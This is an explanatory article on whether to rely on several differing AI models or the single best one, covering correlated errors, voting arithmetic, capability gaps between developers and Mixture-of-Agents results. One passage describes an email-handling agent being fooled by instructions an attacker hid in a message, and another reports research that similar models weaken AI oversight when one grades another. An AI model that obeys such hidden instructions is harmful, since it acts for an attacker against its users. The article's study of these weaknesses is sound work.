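# What It Costs to Rely on Several Different AI Systems Instead of the Best One

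## What does it mean to rely on several AI systems instead of the best one?

The simplest way to use artificial intelligence for a task is to send all the work to the system that does it best. A hospital that wants help with discharge letters can test the language models on the market (programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then answer questions or follow written instructions) and keep the one that makes the fewest mistakes. That model is the single best system, meaning the one that performs best on the task when the hospital uses it alone. The alternative is a mixed pool, a group of AI systems that do the same work but differ in developer, training or design. The members can all answer every question and vote. One member can also check another's work or serve as a backup, or a component called a router can choose which member answers each query.

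Engineers tried this with ordinary software long before anyone tried it with AI. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a version of the same program, and the versions vote on the output. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of the field, reports that Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft and that Boeing decided against it for the 777.

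Diversity helps safety because copies of a system share its flaws. A second copy of a pump protects a plant against a worn bearing, because bearings seldom wear out at the same moment, but it doesn't protect against a mistake in the pump's design. Software has no parts that wear out, so an input that triggers a fault in one copy triggers it in all of them. When thousands of organisations use the same language model, one unusual case or hostile prompt can make every copy fail at once. The failure is also hard to notice, because several copies that give the same wrong answer look like several reviewers who have confirmed it. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* makes this point about networks of AI agents. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes one model that writes a program, defends it and tests it. If the model tends to overlook a security hole while writing, it also tends to overlook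 it while testing.

### Two decisions that are easy to confuse

People argue in the name of diversity both for a company to use several models and for a society to keep several developers in business. But different people make these two decisions, for different reasons.

A company that keeps several AI models does so at its own expense and for its own benefit. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled both models. IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?* cites this as a reason for firms to keep a mix of leading, older and openly downloadable models, so that work can continue if one supplier drops out.

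For society, the reason to rely on several systems is that a fault can spread across sectors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a small number of models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one vulnerability can cause harm in all of them at the same time. No single hospital can fix that by buying a second model. Having many developers isn't enough either, because a country with six developers still has a single point of failure if every hospital buys from the same one. Society can have diversity without anyone running a pool of models, if organisations that each use one model choose different ones.

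A hiring simulation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much this last arrangement is worth. Up to 20 firms ranked the same applicants for the same job, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. If all 20 used one model, three quarters of the applicants would necessarily get no interview anywhere. When each firm drew a model at random from a set of different ones, the share fell to around 20 percent. It would have been 0.3 percent if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of the remaining overlap is surely legitimate, because some applicants fit the job badly, so 0.3 percent is a mathematical baseline that no employer should aim for. Still, the gap between 75 and 20 percent is large, and no individual firm had any reason to care about it.

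The two decisions can even conflict. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 result that a scoring rule shared by many decision-makers can look like the best choice to each of them and still lower their collective welfare, because their mistakes now coincide. The result shows only that this can happen, and other theorists have found cases with the opposite effect. Peng and Garg, whose work Kim and colleagues discuss, argue that applicants can do better on average when all firms use the same algorithm, since those who receive offers have more power to choose among employers.

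### Four costs

Diversity has a price in both cases, and it comes in four parts.

- Some members are weaker. A firm whose best system misreads 2 invoices in 100 adds a system that misreads 5, sends it half the invoices, and now gets 3.5 in 100 wrong.
- Running several systems adds overhead. If three models answer every query, the firm pays three sets of fees, and someone has to build and maintain the component that compares the answers.
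- Safety work gets divided. Twelve testers who have to examine three models can put four people on each.
- Economies of scale disappear. Three developers that each train a model pay three times for work that one developer could have paid for once, or could have done on a larger scale.

The capability gap is the difference in performance between the best system and another member of the pool, and it can reduce safety as well as output. Suppose several AI agents handle a company's incoming mail, and one is easier than the rest to fool with instructions that an attacker has hidden in a message. If the agents vote on every action, the others may outvote the weak one. But if each agent handles its own share of the mail, the attacker only has to reach the weak one, and the company is less safe than it would have been with the best system alone.

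Boeing decided against using separately written versions of the same software on the 777 because of how this diversity would affect an existing safety practice. Separate versions are only useful if the teams that write them stay apart. Boeing concluded that keeping them apart would restrict communication between its software engineers and its system engineers, which it relied on to catch errors in the requirements. It did use different processors in the redundant channels, where the objection did not apply.

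Only some costs grow in proportion to the number of systems. In the software projects that Littlewood and colleagues reviewed, engineers had to code each version separately, so coding costs multiplied. They had to write the requirements only once, but more carefully, because an ambiguity would make correct versions disagree. Testing each version could cost less, since engineers could run the versions against each other and look for differences.

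### What a vote among equals can gain

The clearest case for a mixed pool is a majority vote, the rule that the pool gives the answer that more than half of its members give. Take three members with matched capability, meaning that all perform about equally well, and let each be right with probability r. The vote is right if all three are right, which has probability r³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3r²(1 − r). The sum is

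3r² − 2r³.

With r = 0.90 this comes to 0.972. Errors fall from 10 in 100 to fewer than 3, even though no member has improved. Pooling lowers accuracy when the members are wrong more often than right. With r = 0.40, the vote is right only 35 percent of the time.

This is the smallest case of a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the group becomes more accurate as it grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls that limit untenable for real groups, because their voters are almost never independent. Even voters who have never met can have read the same misleading evidence or learned the same faulty method, so when one is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

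The vote is less accurate if the members sometimes fail together. Suppose that in the same example all three fail on 5 percent of inputs and fail independently on the rest. To keep its overall score of 0.90, each member has to be right on the other 95 percent with probability 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.947. The formula then gives the vote an accuracy of 0.992 on those inputs, or 0.95 × 0.992 ≈ 0.942 over all inputs. The numbers are invented for illustration.

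| | Independent failures | Common cause on 5% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each member | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 0.972 | 0.942 |
| Gain from voting, in percentage points | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Inputs on which two given members both fail | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| Inputs on which all three fail | 0.1% | 5.0% |

The members' scores are the same in both pools, but their error correlation differs. Error correlation is how much more often two systems fail on the same input than they would if their failures were independent. Here two systems fail together on 5.3 percent of inputs, rather than the 1.0 percent expected under independence. The last row is the co-failure rate, the share of inputs on which every member of the pool fails. Adding members to the correlated pool does not help much. Even with a hundred members, the vote would still be wrong on the 5 percent of inputs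 that they all fail on, so its accuracy could not exceed 0.95.

### Where shared failures come from

Several systems that fail together because of something they share, such as data, a specification or a supplier, suffer a common-cause failure. A shared supplier is easy to spot. Shared difficulty is harder, and it is enough by itself to destroy independence. Eckhardt and Lee showed this for software in 1985, in a model that Littlewood and colleagues explain. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program that some team might write fails on input x. Two teams that work in complete isolation produce programs that both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

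(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the chance that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The second is zero only if all inputs are equally hard, which hardly ever happens. In the review's worked example, also invented, a single program fails on 0.58 percent of inputs. If failures were independent, a pair would fail together on 0.0034 percent, but the true figure is 0.37 percent, about a hundred times higher. The pair is still better than one program, but much less reliable than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest.

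Language models find some of the same inputs hard, and they have much else in common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions whose outcomes were known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of the models had probably seen some of the answers in training, which makes the correlations harder to interpret. Possible causes include overlapping training text from the public internet, similar fine-tuning on human ratings and similar architecture. Models can also come to share weaknesses through distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that exploitable defects can pass from the larger model to every model that learns from it, so a pool of models can look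 varied even though they all share a weakness.

The measured correlation between models' errors depends on how much agreement one would expect by chance. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and questions that had three wrong options each, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they had picked the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time. Random picking would give 33 percent, but some wrong options are more tempting than others, which raises agreement even between unrelated models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by using the other models' wrong answers to estimate how tempting each wrong option was. Across 38 models, they still found more agreement than chance would produce. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the largest possible excess, the excess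 averaged 0.167 for pairs whose writing had the most similar statistical patterns and about half that, 0.086, for the least similar pairs. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such conclusions can change drastically with the baseline and with the choice of models and questions. Some correlation seems well established, but any single estimate of its size is much less certain.

### What the money buys, and compared with what

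A vote among three AI systems should be compared with the best single system given the same total budget, because a buyer could have spent that money another way. If the vote scores 0.942 and its members score 0.90, that doesn't show the vote was the better purchase. The average member is irrelevant because nobody would choose it to work alone.

Part of the reason is that more money can also be spent on a single system. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so its owner can run it five times and take a vote over the answers. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) uses this point in an accounting method for teams of AI agents that exchange messages. A team of K agents that talk for T rounds makes about K × T calls to a model, yet researchers often compare it with a single call. In one set of published results that the paper re-analyses, a single run was right 67.0 percent of the time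 and five agents that debated were right 71.5 percent of the time, but a vote over the five agents' opening answers, before any debate, reached 74.7 percent at lower cost. Across nine studies, 53 of the 123 gains over a single run disappeared when the comparison was with repeated runs. These figures measure what conversation among agents adds, not what differences among models add, but the same accounting rule applies to a pool of different models. The pool should get credit for a gain only over an alternative that was allowed to spend at least as much.

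A single system does not always do better than several on the same budget. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found that a team using two to three times as much computing as a single agent only matched it. However, *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) found that several small teams working in parallel beat both separate agents and one big team on the same budget, in tasks where a checker could pick out the best result. For training budgets, *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) compared one large model with a group of smaller ones in a theoretical setting, and which did better depended on the sizes the comparison allowed.

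Besides computing, the budget has to include the cost of safety-testing staff and of the time users spend waiting for the slowest system. In the older field of software, Littlewood and colleagues found too little public data to say whether diversity had made systems more reliable than spending the same effort in other ways would have.

If the price of the three systems in the example would buy one system that scores 0.95, the vote scores 0.8 points lower, and the case for the pool has to rest on something that average accuracy doesn't measure, such as the risk that a supplier drops out overnight. If the same money would buy only a system that scores 0.92, the vote scores higher. Anyone who proposes to pay for diversity therefore has to say both what the money buys and what they are comparing it with.

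## How far behind is the second-best system, and must a system be weaker to be different?

The capability gap between the best AI system and the next best changes quickly. During 2026, the leading developer has been ahead of its closest rival by as little as about three weeks of progress and as much as about five months.

The research organisation Epoch AI tracks the gap using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests into one score per model. Scores are relative to two arbitrary reference points, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 for GPT-5 (August 2025). Epoch finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point equals a little under four weeks of progress. The table compares the scores of the leading model and the best model from any other developer at four moments.

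| 2026 | Leading model | Best model from another developer | Gap in points | Gap in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-January | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI), 155.1 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind), 153.1 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Mid-March | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI), 158.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), 155.0 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Early May | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI), 161.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic), 155.9 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
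| Early August | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), 162.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI), 161.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

By early August four models were within 1.5 points of each other, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI. Epoch's margins of error are about three points either way, so nobody could tell from these scores which of the four was best. A buyer could have used one model from each company and given up almost no performance. Adding a third company would have meant a larger drop. The best model from any other company, Kimi K3 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 5 points behind Claude Fable 5, and Google DeepMind's best was 8 points behind. At the usual pace of progress, those gaps amount to about four and seven months.

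GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September, widened the gap again. Epoch AI's September page on the model gives it a score of 167, about 4.5 points above Claude Fable 5. But on 9 September Artificial Analysis (2026), a company with its own index, found Astra level with Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.1. The results may differ partly because Artificial Analysis compared Astra with a newer Claude model and partly because the two indexes use different tests. Epoch AI also takes some of its data from developers' own reports, which may include only flattering results, but it tries to offset this by running tests itself and adding results from independent leaderboards.

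### Suppliers outside the leading pair

A buyer who worries that a supplier might withdraw a model overnight may want an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Nobody can switch off a copy on the buyer's own servers. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models trail the best model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it identified the best open-weight model and the last date on which the world's best model had not been clearly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

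The average gap in score was 8 points, which would be closer to seven months at 14 points a year. The two figures differ because Epoch counts an open model as caught up once the older leader's advantage falls within the margin of error. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag grows to six months.

The true gap may be wider still. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones, and that leading companies sometimes do not release their best models. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares public with private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also mentions that private tests can overstate the gap, because the people who run them may use outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and a badly hosted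 model scores lower than it should.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how far leading open-weight models lag behind the best models in computer security. The lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

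DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other Chinese model in the test, matched a five-month-old leader on the short tasks. On the long attack, it did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been a leader in hacking even when new. AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has fewer of them, but the pattern should worry a buyer who wants a backup for long, unsupervised work.

The lag has not obviously shrunk since. In an estimate from 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, six to seven months behind. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the higher figure doesn't prove that the gap has grown. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

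Some buyers want suppliers in two countries, so that one government's order can't stop both. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen, according to Epoch AI. Models from other countries are further behind. In Epoch's August scores, the best French model, Mistral Medium 3.5, was 20 points behind Claude Fable 5, the same gap as between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

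### The gap depends on the task

An index averages many tests, so the gap it shows between the best and second-best systems may differ from the gap on a buyer's particular task. When every leading model gets nearly everything right on a test, the second-best can trail by only a point or two. On a new and difficult test, a model that is a few months behind can score far lower.

Models that are about equally far apart on Epoch's index can be much further apart on one test than on another. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by only about 5 points on the index. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve, Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent on 24 July 2026 and Astra scored 62.7 percent on 3 September, a gap of 33 percentage points. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the test, runs models on a Standard harness, which means that each model is run with the same surrounding software.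 GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, is about 6 points behind Astra on the index. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model uses a computer to do office work, OpenAI reports 72.6 percent for Astra and 65.7 percent for Sol, a gap of 7 percentage points.

On Epoch's test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, scores rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months. Open-weight models trail by about seven months, which corresponds to a gap of about 36 percentage points if scores rose at a steady rate. The same lag will produce a smaller gap as scores approach 100 percent.

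If every leading model writes discharge letters well, a hospital can add a second supplier for them with almost no loss of quality. But a firm that relies on something only the newest model can do has no second supplier available, at least for a while.

### Who leads changes every few weeks

How long such a wait lasts depends on how quickly rivals catch up. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then through June 2026, 17 models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, held the lead for a median of about seven weeks each, according to Epoch AI. The longest of these leads, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

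The second-best model is therefore often second only for a short time. A company that commits to one model for a year will probably spend most of that year without the best one. Keeping a second supplier sacrifices less performance than today's scores suggest, because that supplier may have the better model in two months.

But most customers buy from one developer and switch to its next model, and the lead has changed less often between developers than between models. By Epoch's August scores, eight of the 17 changes in the lead were from one OpenAI model to another. Between September 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI held the lead except for two periods, totaling about six weeks, when a Google DeepMind model was ahead. A customer who always used OpenAI's newest release would have missed very little on this measure.

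Some changes of leader may not be real. Epoch counts any increase in the estimated score as a change, even one within the margin of error, and it recalculates old scores when it adds data. One edition of its table has Claude Fable 5 slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, and another has it slightly behind. The small gaps in score are a stronger reason than the number of lead changes to think that using a second supplier loses little performance.

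### Better models make more similar mistakes

A second system of nearly equal quality gives little protection if it fails on the same inputs. Kim and colleagues found that, among 71 models, two that were both wrong picked the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time. They also found agreement in a larger dataset, in which 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two of those models were both wrong, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with the 13 percent expected from random picking.

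They estimated how this agreement depends on who made the two models and how accurate each one is. Models from the same developer agreed more often, but accuracy mattered more on the 71-model leaderboard. The next table applies their estimates to pairs of models from different developers. "Strong" means one standard deviation above the average accuracy, and "weak" means one below.

| Pair of models from different developers | Same wrong answer when both are wrong |
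|---|---|
| Two strong models | 74% |
| One strong and one weak | 58% |
| Two weak models | 52% |
| Random picking | 33% |

A shared developer adds only 2 percentage points here, while replacing a weak partner with a strong one adds 16. But in the larger dataset, a shared developer adds 7 points and a shared basic architecture adds 8, at least roughly as much as accuracy does. In both datasets, the strong models are more alike. The table also suggests that choosing a weak partner is a poor way to get different answers, because even two weak models agree far more often than they would by chance.

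Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same result with a different measure. Accurate models agree often simply because they are often right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions. The measure removes this effect:

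similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer, allowing for how confident each is in every option. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy. Suppose two models are each right on 80 percent of questions with ten options. Unrelated models would both be right on 64 percent and would pick the same wrong option on another 0.4 percent. If the two models actually agree on 75 percent, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.644) / (1 − 0.644), or about 0.30, where zero means no more agreement than chance.

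Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The trend was clearer among models trained to follow instructions, and using a different architecture may not be enough to avoid it.

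The trend also weakens arrangements in which one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The markers favoured models that made mistakes like their own, even after allowing for the marked models' accuracy. One large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67 percent of those from one of Meta's Llama models, although the small Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent on a multiple-choice version of the questions that had an answer key. Kim and colleagues similarly found that markers gave too much credit to models weaker than themselves, because a marker accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one.

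Both studies are limited because they rely mostly on multiple-choice tests and on models from 2025 or earlier. Some of the agreement between models may also come from mistakes in the answer keys. When the key is wrong, every good model is marked wrong for giving the same correct answer, and these cases make up a larger share of a model's recorded errors if it makes few real ones.

More recent evidence points the same way, though. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a study of forecasting, found an average correlation of 0.78 between the errors of models from three developers, even after removing questions whose answers might have leaked into training. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

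As models improve, they can fail together less often even while their mistakes become more similar. Two models that each fail on 30 percent of inputs will both fail on 9 percent if their failures are unrelated. If each fails on only 5 percent, they can't both fail on more than 5 percent, even if they are identical. But as their mistakes become more similar, the second model can catch a smaller share of the first one's remaining failures.

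### It is rare for every model to fail

People rejected by one system may still be accepted by another. *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, a 2025 study, compared 50 language models on six prediction tasks, using four versions of the prompt. It looked for two opposite dangers. The models might all decide alike, leaving a person rejected by one with nowhere to turn, or equally accurate models might decide so differently that the outcome depends on which one an organisation happens to use. The models were similar, but they rarely all failed the same person. Even a single model's answers changed somewhat when the prompt was reworded.

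This doesn't contradict the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, in which around 20 percent of applicants got no interview. Each simulated firm turned away three quarters of its applicants, so many people would be rejected by every firm even if the firms' rankings differed moderately. In tasks where each model gets most cases right, it should be much less common for all of them to fail the same person.

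Tests of knowledge give similar results. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models in its sample failed on the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions, or about 1.3 percent. In the study of Colombian law, the best of 15 models was right on 90.5 percent of the questions and at least one model was right on 98.4 percent, so some other model had the right answer to most of the questions that the best one got wrong.

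Some of that result is luck, so the weaker models know less than it suggests. The study nonetheless describes the group as knowing the answer. If 37 models guessed at random on a question with ten options, at least one would be right 98 percent of the time. A buyer gains nothing from a lucky guess without a way to recognise it. A majority vote of the 15 models on Colombian law was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, worse than the best model alone. In open-ended work, with no options to guess from, inputs that every model gets wrong may well be more common.

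Researchers saw shared failures before large language models were in wide use. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study, led by Connor Toups and Rishi Bommasani, that examined nine commercial systems for text, images and speech between 2020 and 2022, using 1.7 million data points. In every setting, the competing systems all succeeded or all failed on the same case more often than would be expected from their accuracy. When one system improved, it mainly helped people whom its competitors already served well and did little for those whom every system had failed.

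In a related test on 656 images of skin lesions, three models had the same outcome more often than expected for patients with darker skin and slightly less often for those with lighter skin. Two dermatologists who judged the same images showed no such disparity. The overall rate of shared failure can therefore be low even when the rate for one group is higher.

### What a buyer can get

Suppose a company's best system fails on 5 percent of inputs, and the company adds a second system as a check. A person decides whenever the two disagree. Suppose also that when both fail, they give the same wrong answer and nobody notices. The numbers below are invented, but the evidence suggests that the first two rows are closer than the others to the systems on the market.

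| Second system | Failures nobody notices | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Strong and similar: fails on 5%, including four fifths of the best system's failures | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Weaker and somewhat different: fails on 15%, including half of the best system's failures | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Weaker and unrelated: fails on 15% | 0.75% | 14.25% |
| Strong and unrelated: fails on 5% | 0.25% | 4.75% |

The strong and similar system is easy to buy. It protects well against the loss of a supplier and catches one in five of the best system's mistakes. The weaker one catches half of them but raises five false alarms for every real mistake it catches. Whether it is worth using depends on how much harm a missed mistake does compared with the time people spend checking false alarms. It could easily be worth using to check discharge letters.

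Nobody knows how to build the system in the last row on purpose. Goel and colleagues call it an open problem to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable. Both studies observed existing models and didn't test the effect of changing one, so we don't know whether a model must be less capable to be more independent. If strong models converge because developers use the same data and methods, a developer who worked differently might build one that is both capable and independent. If they converge because the remaining questions mislead any good reasoner, or because the answer keys are wrong, no developer could do much about it.

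A weaker model sometimes has knowledge that a stronger one lacks. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones, across 15 language tasks. The larger models improved more when the two had made different mistakes before this training. The smaller model got some questions right that the larger model got wrong even after training on the correct answers. When the larger model was trained on the smaller one's answers instead, it got 42 percent of those questions right. The models in this experiment were small by current standards, and may have differed more than today's leading models do.

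Buyers can still choose among existing systems, and some pairs are much less alike than others. On the 71-model leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used, all but 2.5 percent of pairs shared more wrong answers than random picking would produce. A company with a few hundred past cases and known correct answers can run several candidates on them and count how many of its best system's mistakes each one repeats. Two candidates with the same accuracy can differ a good deal on that count, and a public accuracy ranking doesn't show the difference.

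## When does a pool of weaker models answer better than the best single model?

Language models share mistakes, and in most experiments a vote that includes weaker models scores below the best member alone. If their mistakes were independent, two weaker models could improve on a strong one quite easily. Pools do better when their members are about equally good, when all of them get many questions wrong, or when a task has many useful answers.

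### How good the weaker members have to be

Take one strong member that is right with probability p and two weaker ones that are each right with probability q. Each question has two possible answers, and errors are independent. The majority vote is right if both weaker members are right, which has probability q², or if the strong member and exactly one weaker member are right, which has probability 2pq(1 − q). Its accuracy is

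q² + 2pq(1 − q).

The vote differs from the strong member's answer only when both weaker members disagree with it. Then they either correct a mistake, which has probability (1 − p)q², or overturn a right answer, which has probability p(1 − q)². The vote beats the strong member if corrections are more common, which means

(q / (1 − q))² > p / (1 − p).

Each fraction is a member's odds of being right, so the weaker members' odds must each exceed the square root of the strong member's odds. A strong member with p = 0.90 has odds of 9 to 1, so the weaker ones need odds above 3 to 1, or q above 0.75. Two members at 0.70 would correct the strong member on 4.9 percent of questions and overturn its right answer on 8.1 percent, lowering accuracy from 0.90 to 0.868. If the two weaker members differ in accuracy, the product of their odds must exceed the strong member's odds.

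| Strong member's error rate | Error rate below which two weaker members help |
|---|---|
| 20% | 33% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 1% | 9% |

This is a lenient condition. The best model could have partners that make several times as many mistakes and still gain from their votes.

Shared mistakes raise the accuracy that the weaker members need for the pool to beat the strong one, by an amount that depends on which members share them. Suppose the strong member still scores 0.90, but all three members fail together on 5 percent of inputs. The weaker ones then need to score above 0.77 instead of 0.75. If all three fail together on 8 percent, they need about 0.80.

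Mistakes that the weaker members share only with each other lower a pool's accuracy more. *Diversity Matters* (2026), a study of models that work with both images and text, describes a pool in which all members except the best sometimes give the same answer, right or wrong, and outvote it. If a strong member scores 0.90 and two weaker ones score 0.80 each, a majority vote scores 0.928 when their errors are independent. When the weaker two copy each other, they decide the vote, and its accuracy falls to 0.80. If they do this on more than 22 percent of questions, the pool is less accurate than the strong member alone.

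### What weighted voting changes

A plain vote counts a weak member as much as a strong one. If errors are independent and the members' accuracies are known, the best rule weights each member by the logarithm of its odds of being right and picks the answer with the larger total. A member at 0.90 gets a weight of 2.20, and a member at 0.70 gets 0.85. Two members at 0.70 have a combined weight of 1.69, so they cannot outweigh the strong one, and the pool scores 0.90 instead of the 0.868 it would score with a plain vote. Two members at 0.80 have a combined weight of 2.77 and can outweigh it.

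With three members, weighting the votes only prevents the loss, but with more members it can also produce a gain. If the strong member has four partners at 0.70, a plain vote scores 0.890. A weighted vote in which all four partners must agree to overrule the strong member scores 0.917.

In theory, a correctly weighted pool is never worse than its best member, but someone has to estimate the weights from past cases. The right weights also depend on which members make the same mistakes, so five models that usually fail together shouldn't count as five independent opinions.

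*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) works out what a selection rule could achieve given both the models' accuracies and their shared mistakes. If errors are independent, the best pool of a given size consists of the most accurate models available. But if errors are correlated, a less accurate model can be the better addition because it contributes more new information.

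They also show that adding models can't remove all errors. In their theoretical model, each system has a hidden score on each question, part of which is common to all systems. If every system is right with probability α, and the common part accounts for a share ρ of the variation in scores, then even an unlimited number of systems will err with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With α = 0.90 and ρ = 0.5, the error rate can fall from 10 percent to 3.5 percent but no further.

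Another option is to skip the vote and use the most confident model's answer. *Diversity Matters* argues that this does at least as well as the best model in the pool, no matter how many weaker models agree on a wrong answer. But the argument depends on more confident answers being right more often, so a weak model that is confidently wrong can still make the pool's answer wrong.

### Six models or six answers from one model

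Some of the enthusiasm for mixing language models comes from Mixture-of-Agents, a method that Junlin Wang and colleagues published in 2024. Several models each answer the same request. Another model, the aggregator, reads their answers and writes a new one based on them. The method is more flexible than a vote because the aggregator can combine parts of several answers, and it works for tasks such as writing a letter, where no two answers are identical.

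*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the gain came from using different models or just from having several answers. The same aggregator received either one answer from each of six models or six answers from the best of the six, a setup called Self-MoA. The results were scored on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge based on GPT-4 compares each answer with one written by GPT-4. The score is the percentage of comparisons won, adjusted because the judge tends to prefer longer answers.

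| What the user receives | Score |
|---|---|
| One answer from an average member of the six | 37.3 |
| One answer from the best of the six | 53.1 |
| A combination of six answers, one from each model | 59.1 |
| A combination of six answers from the best model | 65.7 |

The mixture scored 6.0 points higher than a single answer from its best member, but six answers from that member scored 12.6 points higher. The six models' individual scores ranged from 25.4 to 53.1, so five of the six answers in the mixture came from models that were clearly worse than the best.

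In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used three small models, one good at general knowledge, one at programming and one at mathematics. They tried 13 mixtures of the models, each producing six answers in total, and compared them with six answers from the specialist for the task. The specialist beat the best mixture on all three tests. Its lead was only 0.1 points on general knowledge but 3.75 points on programming.

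Mixing models scored slightly higher than the best single model in one setting, where questions from the three tests were pooled and the system wasn't given each question's type. The best single model for the whole set was the programming specialist, and six answers from it averaged 59.69 percent. Two of the 13 mixtures did better, at 59.86 and 60.04 percent, and both combined the programming and mathematics specialists. Using the right specialist for each test scored 62.73 percent, so recognising the type of question improved the score much more than mixing did.

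The result also depends on the aggregator, which can lose some of what a strong model got right if it is weak at the task. On the mathematics test, one answer from the mathematics specialist was right 69.6 percent of the time, but accuracy fell to 68.4 percent when the general-knowledge model combined several of the specialist's answers.

To separate the effects of quality and diversity, Li and colleagues varied both the mixture and the randomness of the answers, which gave more than 70 combinations on each test. They measured quality as the average accuracy of the six answers and diversity as how much the answers differed. They estimated how much the final score rose when either one increased by one standard deviation.

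| Test | Gain from higher quality, in points | Gain from more diversity, in points |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Programming (CRUX) | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 4.7 | 2.8 |

Diversity helped on every test when quality stayed the same. But quality mattered more, and with the models available, more diversity usually meant lower quality.

Even when two models were nearly equal, combining them didn't always beat taking more answers from the better one. Two models that scored 66.2 and 66.4 percent on general knowledge reached 70.7 percent when each contributed three answers, but six answers from the slightly better model reached 71.3 percent. In another test, Li and colleagues first combined 30 answers from one model and then added a second model. Adding an equally good model raised accuracy by about 2 points, while adding one that was 5 points worse lowered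 it by more than 1.5 points. A second model may be more useful once further answers from the first no longer add anything new.

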